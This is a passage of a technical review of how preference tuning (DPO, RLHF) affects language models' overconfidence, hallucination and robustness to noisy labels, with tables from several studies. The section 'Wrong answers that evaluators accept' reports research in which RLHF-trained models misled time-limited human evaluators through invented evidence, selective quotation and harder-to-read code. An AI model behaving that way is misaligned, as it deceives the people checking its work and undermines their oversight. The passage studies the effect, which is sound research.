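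Huang and colleagues conclude that overconfidence emerges in the late layers, where confidence surges. But the study included only answers that ended with at least 95% confidence, so the same surge occurred for right answers and in the base model. It therefore reflects how the network reaches any confident answer rather than what tuning changed. They also report in an appendix that tuned models had already narrowed their predictions much more than base models by layer 16, which suggests that some of the change happens earlier.

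After preference tuning, the internal states still contain information about which answers are right. Simple classifiers trained on Mistral's states separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 before tuning, depending on the layer, and the range was almost the same after ten passes of DPO. Similarly, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified directions in a base model's internal states that control its stated confidence, and adjusting the tuned model along those directions still changed its confidence ratings.

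Tuning may thus damage how models express doubt more than the information behind that doubt. One of Huang and colleagues' prompting tests also suggests this. They told tuned models to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Qwen3-8B then avoided 75% of its confident errors but lost only 35% of its confident right answers. In three other models, the prompt removed only 5 to 18% of confident errors. The paper's main text reports a 5.6% reduction, apparently because it pairs Qwen's loss of right answers with another model's reduction in errors.

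However, the model does lack some knowledge. When Mistral made a confident error, the true answer's first token typically ranked 42nd among the model's candidates on PopQA and 6th on TriviaQA. For obscure subjects, the true answer often ranked too low for any adjustment of confidence to recover it.

### Which stage of training adds the confidence?

Comparing a base model with a released chat model doesn't show which changes came from preference tuning and which came from the rest of post-training. A few developers publish the model after every stage, so the effect of each stage can be measured separately. Huang and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 series, built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the preference labels with an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right.

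| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Lower entropy means that the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Of the 789 confident errors that post-training added, 25% appeared with SFT, 46% with DPO and 29% with RLVR. DPO, the only one of these stages that uses preference labels, added the most errors but less than half of the total. Each stage starts from the previous stage's model and uses its own data, so these shares describe one training recipe rather than each method's effect in general. This is the paper's cleanest comparison across stages because answers averaged about three tokens at every stage.

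Their other series shows how much answer length can distort the confidence measure. It runs from Mistral-7B to Zephyr, a chat model tuned with DPO. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall doesn't mean that SFT made the model cautious, because its wrong answers also grew from 3 tokens to about 13. A full sentence contains many words that the model could easily have replaced with others, and those words lower the average even if the model is certain of the fact. With a threshold of 80% instead of 95%, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

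Huang and colleagues treat the entropy of the first token as a measure that answer length doesn't affect. It fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. The measure works when an answer begins with the name or date asked for. But Zephyr's answers ran to 30 or 40 tokens, and a reply that long often starts with a word such as "The", so low entropy may only reflect certainty about how to begin the sentence.

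Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing meanings instead of tokens. In their Mistral-7B series, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This is the strongest independent evidence that the preference-tuning stage is responsible, although it comes from a single series.

Tan and colleagues tested the stages of Olmo2-7B on TriviaQA, and there the answer depended on how they measured confidence.

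| Measure of confidence | ECE after SFT | ECE after DPO | ECE after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Token probabilities became less reliable at each stage, but stated confidence became more reliable. So did semantic entropy, which is based on how much sampled answers agree in meaning. The improvement in semantic entropy (last row) seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' result, since both methods compare sampled answers by meaning. The model and the exact formula differed, and either could explain the discrepancy.

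Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence ratings were worse than base models', whereas Leng and colleagues' ordinary PPO training worsened ratings in fewer than half of their comparisons with the SFT model. Both findings can be true if stated confidence worsens mostly during SFT. The Olmo2 figures are consistent with that explanation, but they start after SFT, so they don't show any earlier changes.

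### Repeating preference tuning on the same pairs

Running DPO on a model gives more direct evidence than comparing released models. Huang and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Mistral's developers had already tuned this starting model, although Huang and colleagues sometimes call it an unaligned base. It made 1,615 confident errors before the experiment.

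One pass of DPO raised that to 1,630, though a second table gives 1,641 for what appears to be the same setup. The effect is tiny and depends on $\beta$. After one pass with $\beta$ at 0.05, which lets the model change more, it made 1,701 confident errors. With $\beta$ at 0.20, it made 1,595, fewer than before DPO. Almost all of this model's confident errors therefore came from its earlier training.

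After eight passes, the number of confident errors had risen much further, to 2,409, an increase of 49%, while the total number of wrong answers grew by only about 8%. Because the DPO loss sets no limit on the margin, further passes on the same pairs can keep increasing the model's certainty. But after ten passes the number of confident errors fell to 2,137, even though the gap between the model's top two tokens kept growing, so a larger gap doesn't reliably produce more of these errors.

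Huang and colleagues report no runaway growth in the gap for another model, Qwen3-8B. They attribute this to its high initial entropy, which is surprising because their theorem predicts unlimited growth when the reference model spreads its probability widely. This short run doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that the theorem poorly predicts which real models will become overconfident.

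For a Llama model that had been through only SFT before DPO, the paper reports that confident errors rose from 102 after the first DPO pass to 132 after the second. It gives no count from before DPO under the same conditions, so we can't tell from this experiment how the first pass changed the count.

### Putting a ceiling on the margin

Huang and colleagues' remedy, bounded dynamic margin DPO (BDM-DPO), stops rewarding a pair once its margin is large enough. The loss on a pair becomes

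$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta m,\;M_{\max})\big),\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\,\exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

where $m$ is the margin, $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The main experiments use $M_0=3.8$ and $\gamma=1$. If the reference model is certain how to begin, the ceiling is 3.8, and if it has no idea at all, the ceiling is 1.4. Once $\beta m$ exceeds the ceiling, the loss no longer changes with the margin, and the pair stops influencing training.

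The table compares the two methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. It leaves out the second to fifth passes, for which the paper's counts conflict.

| Passes | DPO: confident errors | DPO: accuracy | Bounded: confident errors | Bounded: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,615 | 47.8% | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

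After eight passes, the model trained with the bounded method made 35% fewer confident errors than the one trained with DPO, which is the paper's headline result. It made only 3% fewer than the starting model, so the method mostly prevents the harm of excessive training and does little about the confident errors already present. Stopping ordinary DPO after one pass would give most of the same benefit.

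The bound also seems to preserve accuracy more than it limits average confidence. After ten passes, ECE was 0.410 with DPO and 0.363 with the bound. This difference of 0.047 equals the difference in accuracy, so if both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was the same, about 84%.

Adjusting the ceiling to the reference model's uncertainty helped little more than keeping it fixed. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the starting model made 140 confident errors, and it made 153 after one pass of DPO. A fixed ceiling reduced this to 142 and the default adjustable ceiling to 138, but the difference of four errors between them could easily be due to chance.

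### Does the preference dataset matter?

Huang and colleagues repeated the single pass of DPO with 3,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, keeping the model and settings the same. The resulting model made 1,718 confident errors, against 1,630 with UltraFeedback. The difference may not be due to noisier human labels, because the datasets also differ in topics, answers and conversational style. It is also unclear whether HH-RLHF is noisier, since reward models' scores contradicted roughly similar shares of the labels in both datasets.

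The other measures don't show more overconfidence from HH-RLHF either. Compared with UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF produced a smaller gap between the top two tokens (3.67 against 3.90), a lower ECE (0.362 against 0.377) and slightly higher accuracy. So which dataset did more harm depends on whether one counts errors made with over 95% confidence or averages over all confidence levels.

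## Does preference tuning add factual errors?

Preference tuning can make a model state more falsehoods, but it doesn't always. In the most direct experiment, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of seven models and lowered it in the other two, leaving the average almost unchanged. Reversing the labels that favoured a false answer over a true one lowered the rate in all five models tested, so wrong labels probably add errors. In other experiments, preference tuning improved truthfulness scores, but those scores can rise without any gain in knowledge.

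### Reversing the labels that favour false answers

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) changed the labels in a preference dataset and then measured hallucination. They started from the Skywork corpus of about 80,000 pairs, whose labels come from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual or hallucinated. To get more false answers, the researchers had a language model rewrite some correct ones to include two or three plausible errors.

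They then selected a fixed mix of 45,000 pairs. Both answers were factual in 15,000 pairs, both were hallucinated in 10,000, and one was factual and the other hallucinated in the remaining 20,000. In some of these mixed pairs, the original label marked the hallucinated answer as preferred. The method, called F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO), reverses those labels and leaves all the others unchanged.

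Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rated the factuality of the models' answers to held-out prompts on a scale of 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored below 5, which counted as hallucinations. The last two columns show results when training also included a second change, an added margin.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO, labels reversed | DPO, margin added | F-DPO (both changes) |
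|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | not tested | not tested | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | not tested | not tested | 11.6 |

Chaduvula and colleagues write that ordinary DPO frequently makes factuality worse. It did in most of the models, but the average rate only went from 22.0% to 22.1%, because a large fall in Qwen3-8B offset the rises elsewhere. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests the test had 500 prompts. If so, the difference between two rates has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The rises in Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are about twice their standard errors, but the other three could be due to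 chance.

Reversing the labels had a clearer effect. With the same prompts and answers, it lowered the average rate across the five models from 20.0% to 16.3%. In three of the four models that ordinary DPO had made worse, the rate returned to its starting level or fell below it. In the fourth, LLaMA-3-8B, it ended 0.2 points above that level, or one answer in 500. So the misordered pairs seem to account for the whole increase in this dataset. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how many labels they reversed, so the result doesn't show how much harm a given share of wrong labels does.

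They attribute the increase to labels that reward fluent, confident answers whether or not they are true. Their helpfulness scores fit that explanation. GPT-4o-mini rated fewer of the answers from all seven models as inadequate after ordinary DPO, including those from the five models that hallucinated more. In LLaMA-3-8B, for example, inadequate answers fell from 33.0% to 21.6% while hallucinations rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

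### Giving more weight to factual differences

The second part of F-DPO changes how strongly training responds to pairs that set a factual answer against a hallucinated one. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),\qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

where $m$ is the usual margin, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are 1 if the preferred or rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if it is factual. When both answers have the same status, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. When the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, $\Delta h$ is 1 and the formula subtracts $\lambda$ from the margin. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$.

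The subtraction makes a pair influence training for longer. With $\beta = 0.1$, an ordinary pair has almost no weight left at a margin of 50. A pair with the subtraction starts with a weight of almost 1, still has 0.99 at a margin of 50, and drops to 0.5 only at a margin of 100. Training therefore keeps separating true answers from false ones long after ordinary DPO would have mostly moved on to other pairs.

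In four of the five models, the added margin reduced hallucination more than reversing the labels did, and combining the two worked best. Chaduvula and colleagues take the success of the margin alone as a sign of robustness to noisy labels, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation, that the "margin only" runs in effect corrected the labels by ignoring the misordered pairs almost completely. If the label favours a hallucinated answer over a factual one and nobody reverses it, $\Delta h$ is -1, so the formula adds 100 to the margin instead of subtracting it. With $\beta = 0.1$, that cuts the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to less than 0.0001.

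Pairs with two hallucinated answers mattered less. Leaving them out raised F-DPO's hallucination rate in three models and lowered it in two. A model may still learn something useful about relevance or clarity from a label that ranks one false answer above another.

F-DPO pushes the margin up, whereas Huang and colleagues cap it to limit confident errors. F-DPO could make a model both more accurate and more overconfident, but Chaduvula and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

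### What the judge counted as a hallucination

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model could score higher by learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. On a sample of answers, its factuality assessments had a correlation of 0.8 with human ones. This is good agreement, but the training labels and test scores could still share errors.

The labelling instructions also require GPT-4o-mini to mark an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. A hedged true answer might well be marked this way. If so, and it is paired with a confident false answer, both get the same mark, and F-DPO keeps the original preference label even if that label favours the false answer. The method may therefore miss some of the errors that raters' preference for assertive text would cause.

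GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers for factuality, sometimes marked them down for being harmful rather than false. One prompt asked for a character who would explain how to bypass an agency's encryption. The ordinary DPO model complied and got 1 out of 10, on the grounds that its answer promoted illegal actions. The F-DPO model objected and got 9. If the test contained many such prompts, part of the change in the "hallucination rate" reflects how readily the models complied with harmful requests.

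On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in six of the seven models, and the average went from 3.5% to 4.5%. Llama-3.2-1B, whose rate rose from 11.0% to 15.0%, accounts for more than half of that increase. These results are somewhat better evidence of harm than the main test, because the prompts didn't come from the rebalanced dataset. But F-DPO helped much less than in the main test. It lowered the average only to 3.1%, and the rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts, rose from 1.7% before tuning to 3.0%.

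The artificial mix of pairs may explain some of the difference. Pairing a correct answer with a copy that contains planted errors focuses training on factual accuracy. Pairs in ordinary preference data usually differ in many other ways too, and few datasets would have such a high share of pairs that compare a true answer with a false one.

### Truthfulness can improve without new knowledge

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 questions from TruthfulQA. After ordinary DPO, the multiple-choice score with a single correct option fell from 50.0% to 47.2%, while the score that allows several true options rose from 35.7% to 36.2%. A drop of 2.8 points on 500 questions could be due to chance, though they say it confirms that DPO harms factuality. F-DPO raised the two scores to 58.5% and 53.1%.

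TruthfulQA scores improved much more in experiments that started from SFT models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tulu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA and knowledge with MMLU. The table shows some of the results.

| Preference data | Source of the labels | Pairs | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
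|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 55.4 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores for separate qualities | 60,908 | 69.3 | 55.3 |
| StackExchange | Votes by website users | 500,000 | 67.4 | 55.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Human raters | 158,530 | 65.6 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Votes by chatbot users | 34,269 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| PRM800k | Correct against incorrect maths solutions | 6,949 | 54.7 | 55.3 |

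In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, preference tuning raised TruthfulQA scores by up to 12.7 points, while MMLU scores stayed within a point of their starting value with every dataset. PPO training on UltraFeedback brought TruthfulQA to 71.5 and MMLU to 56.0. The researchers conclude that preference tuning is better at teaching style and chat skills than at teaching new facts.

The two benchmarks can diverge because a model's training data may already contain the information needed to reject the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. For example, a large part of the internet probably includes both the myth that people use only 10% of their brains and its correction. Tuning that favours careful explanations can make a model trained on that text give the correction more often, without teaching it any new facts.

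TruthfulQA scores also depend on how informative the answers are. Ivison and colleagues had the models write their own answers, and two trained classifiers judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Only answers that passed both tests counted. A model can therefore raise its score by replacing evasive replies with fuller ones, even if it makes no fewer false claims. SFT on the original Llama 2 base model raised TruthfulQA from 32.7 to 56.6 but MMLU only from 52.0 to 55.4, which shows how much the TruthfulQA score depends on learning to answer properly.

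Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation for the UltraFeedback result. Ivison and colleagues used a version of the dataset from which its publishers had removed the TruthfulQA prompts. When they trained a model only on 811 pairs built from those prompts, its score fell slightly, to 55.7.

Datasets with more reliable labels also didn't consistently give better results. PRM800k's labels are among the most objective, because one solution in each pair reached the right answer and the other didn't, yet training on it lowered TruthfulQA by 2 points. StackExchange votes reflect popularity as well as accuracy, but training on them raised the score by almost 11. The data's subject and quantity probably matter more here. PRM800k covers only maths, and when Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange to about 61,000 pairs, the score dropped to 56.2, just below the SFT model's. A higher TruthfulQA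 score is therefore weak evidence that the preference labels were correct.

MMLU has a different limitation. Its questions are multiple choice, so it wouldn't detect if tuning left a model's knowledge unchanged but led it to invent more details in long answers.

### Clearer comparisons produce larger gains

Later work shows that the choice of answer pairs strongly affects the result. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated answers to each prompt with 30 models and compared several ways of picking two of them. A large Qwen model scored answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Most methods treated the answer with the higher average score as the preferred one. The researchers then used DPO to train the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, which had scored 46.8% on TruthfulQA before this training.

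| How the two answers were chosen | Average gap in judge's score | Gain on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the 30 | 3.3 | +15.0 points |
| Predicted best and worst, with some randomness | 2.8 | +14.3 points |
| Qwen 32B preferred to Qwen 0.6B | 1.6 | +13.0 points |
| Two at random | 1.0 | +5.6 points |
| Two predicted to be among the best | 0.3 | +1.3 points |

The gains grew with the gap in quality between the answers. This may be partly because labels are more reliable when the better answer is obvious, and Melikidze and colleagues describe large gaps as a less noisy signal. But the model can also learn more from a correct label when the gap is large. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from fewer wrong labels. Better preferred answers didn't produce larger gains on their own. When both answers in a pair were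 strong, the preferred ones scored 4.86 on average, compared with 4.55 for Qwen 32B's, but the model learned much less from those pairs.

The third method labelled the larger model's answer as preferred in every pair, even when the larger model was wrong and the smaller one was right. The TruthfulQA score still rose by 13 points. It seems doubtful that the benchmark tests knowledge recall, as Melikidze and colleagues treat it, when the score can rise this much without anyone checking a fact. However, a larger model's answers will usually contain fewer errors than a tiny model's.

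These gains are unlikely to be training noise. Five DPO runs on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Repeating the random element of the second method gave an average gain of 13.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

Melikidze and colleagues also trained on the original Skywork pairs, the corpus that Chaduvula and colleagues modified, and the TruthfulQA score rose by 4.8 points. The Skywork labels therefore don't lower truthfulness scores in every setting. The starting model may explain the difference. Tulu 3 had only been through SFT, so it had much to gain from a first round of preference tuning. Chaduvula and colleagues started from finished chat models, which developers usually preference-tune before release, and another round on different data could undo some of the earlier benefit. The two studies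 also used different pairs and scoring methods, and neither tested this explanation.

### Earlier findings on invented facts

The first widely cited figures came from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't there in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference labels from that of imitating good examples.

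These tasks were also easier to rate, because raters could check an answer against the text in front of them. A question about an obscure person comes with no such text. Ouyang and colleagues list both making up facts and "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's faults, so the model was not always overconfident.

By contrast, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the usual combination of SFT and preference tuning failed to improve factual accuracy and often led models to produce more false statements. They traced the problem to both stages, and in particular to training on information that was unfamiliar to the model. If an example answer states a fact that the model doesn't know, imitating it encourages the model to make claims that its own knowledge doesn't support. Correcting labels wouldn't solve this problem, because the example can be true. When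 they changed both stages to take factuality into account, the models gave more factual answers and still followed instructions.

Chaduvula and colleagues' later TruthfulQA results also suggest that SFT can make a model considerably less truthful. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on questions with one correct option from 50.0% to 37.1%, a much larger fall than after DPO. SFT on only factually correct examples gave 39.3%, which recovered little of the loss. Ordinary DPO after this factual SFT raised the score to 45.2%. These figures fit Lin and colleagues' view that training on true examples isn't enough, although a change in answering style could also lower a multiple-choice score.

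### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Accuracy can stay the same while errors become harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reading comprehension and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. For the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python solutions to difficult problems.

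The researchers trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

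Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. Each evaluator had 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
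| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

RLHF barely improved the models' actual correctness in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column using only questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first reading experiment, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two answers. They also approved wrong answers with more confidence than before RLHF.

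After RLHF, the reading model sometimes supported a wrong choice with invented evidence or selective quotation, so its explanations could contain new falsehoods even when its choice was no worse. The programming model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for. Counting only final answers would miss these changes and suggest that RLHF had done little harm.

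The evaluators had limited time and the models were small by current standards, so the rates may not hold for careful reviewers or newer models. The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers designed to be easy to satisfy. But the first reading reward came from labellers with no time limit, so removing the limit doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem. Those labellers had judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, and during PPO the model could find persuasive arguments unlike any they had seen.

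This is a problem for developers who collect new labels after each round of tuning. If the evaluators in the first reading experiment had supplied the labels for another round, they would have approved about two thirds of the wrong answers in the last column, up from two fifths before RLHF. Even with the same people and time limit, the labels would be noisier because tuning had changed the answers being judged.

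## What happens when labels are deliberately flipped, and do robust losses help?

Researchers flip labels deliberately to measure how much harm a known share of wrong labels does. Random flips do fairly little harm until about a third of the labels are wrong. Flips that depend on the answers, for example on their length, can do much more damage at the same rate. Several "robust" losses reduce the damage, but the two simplest corrections barely beat ordinary DPO in a direct comparison under random flips. The experiments scored models on win rates, unsafe answers and the ranking of answers, so they don't show whether robust losses reduce hallucination or overconfidence.

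### Random errors at increasing rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to tune T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to reply as a helpful assistant. To know which labels were wrong, they trained a much larger reward model on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. They could then set the share of wrong labels anywhere up to 50%. They used the same reward model to compare each tuned model's answers with those of the SFT model.

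The experiments used three kinds of label error. Random flips reverse each label with the same probability. "Stochastic" noise makes errors more likely when the two answers have similar scores, as when a rater struggles to choose between them. "Gaussian" noise adds a random error to each answer's score before the scores are compared, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

Up to a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The tuned model was still better than the SFT model with 45% of the labels wrong, and was worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. This accelerating decline fits Im and Li's result that the number of pairs needed can grow as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the flip rate. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 30% multiplies that number by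 2.25, and raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4.

The three kinds of error did similar harm at equal rates, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the harm depends on the rate of errors rather than their type. But this conclusion covers only errors like the three they tested, which don't consistently favour answers with a particular feature, such as length or a confident tone.

Stronger regularisation didn't help. Raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, generally didn't offset the noise and sometimes reduced the win rate further. Increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful. A higher $\beta$ should still make the tuned model less certain, but the win rate doesn't measure certainty.

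### Flips that depend on the answers

Later experiments used newer models, and two used non-random flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 pairs with random flips and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference answers. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) randomly flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset which labels the safer of two answers.

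*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random flips with flips based on answer length that taught the model to prefer shorter answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* used a small, randomly initialised model to compute each pair's flip probability from features such as the answers' length and probability. The researchers flipped every pair with a flip probability above 80%, and adjusted the small model to get the total number of flips they wanted.

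The table shows results for ordinary DPO, in percent. Reward accuracy is the share of correctly labeled test pairs in which the model's implied score is higher for the better answer, so guessing would give 50%.

| Source | Model and data | Flips | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* | Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | Random | Win rate | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
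| The same | Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | Random | Win rate | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Random | Win rate | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – |
| Cho and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | Random | Reward accuracy | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| The same | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | By length | Reward accuracy | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
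| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | By features of the pair | Reward accuracy | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| The same | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | By features of the pair | Reward accuracy | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |

Cho and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, keeping the model and data fixed. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 1 point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by nearly 12. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, since accuracy with length-based flips was lower at 10% than at 20%, but it was below accuracy with random flips at every rate. Flips based on length all train the model toward the same wrong rule, whereas random flips partly cancel out.

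The results on HH_Golden, where the better answer usually stands out, show how completely a model can learn such a rule. At every flip rate, the DPO model's error rate in ranking test pairs was close to the share of training labels the researchers had flipped. It ranked 16.5% of pairs wrongly when they flipped 20% of the labels, and 41.4% when they flipped 40%. One would expect this from a model that ranked most pairs correctly but reversed its judgement on the kinds of pair whose labels had been flipped.

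In the same paper's UltraFeedback experiments, the researchers removed pairs with nearly equal answer scores before flipping any labels, but they kept those pairs for the run without flips. The drop between 0% and 10% flipped labels therefore reflects a smaller and different training set as well as the flips.

No experiment in the table flipped labels based on hedging or confident wording. The closest substitute is flipping based on length, and those results suggest that even a small share of labels with a consistent bias can do a lot of harm.

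### Label smoothing stops at a fixed margin

Label smoothing, known in this setting as conservative DPO or cDPO, is the simplest correction. Someone who expects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels to be wrong can train on every pair as if the label had probability $1-\varepsilon$ of being right. Let $z=\beta m$ be the scaled margin and $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ the ordinary DPO loss on a pair. The smoothed loss mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

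$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}(z)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

The slope of $\ell(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the slope of $\ell(-z)$ is $\sigma(z)$, which equals $1-\sigma(-z)$. Adding the two in proportion gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}}{dz}=-(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-z)+\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(-z)\big)=-\big(\sigma(-z)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Training pushes the margin up as long as $\sigma(-z)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. It stops when the two are equal, at

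$$z=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

and pulls the margin back if it goes higher. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the stopping point is 1.39. Smoothing therefore gives a pair with one label the limit that ordinary DPO lacks.

However, the limit applies to the scaled margin. With $\beta=0.1$, a scaled margin of 1.39 is a log-probability margin of 13.9, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $4^{10}$, or just over a million. A model that starts at 50/50 between a true date and a false one would end with 99.9999% on whichever date the label favoured. Even if it started with 1% on the false date, one wrong label could raise that to 99.99% before smoothing stopped the increase.

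A larger $\beta$ makes the same smoothing much stricter. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds change by a factor of 16, so a model that starts at 50/50 stops at 94%. Stopping at 80% with $\beta=0.1$ would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.47, which amounts to treating each label as little better than a coin toss. At commonly used settings, smoothing can keep margins from growing without limit and still let the model become nearly certain.

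### The unbiased correction sets no limit

Robust DPO, or rDPO, has a different goal. It tries to recover the loss that the correct labels would have given, by subtracting some of the opposite label's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the correct label corresponds to $z$, and a random flip reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$. The average loss over many such flips is

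$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(z)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(-z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(z)=\ell(z)$$

because the terms with $\ell(-z)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The correction is thus right on average, provided the flips are random and the assumed rate is correct.

It does the opposite of smoothing to a single pair. Its slope is

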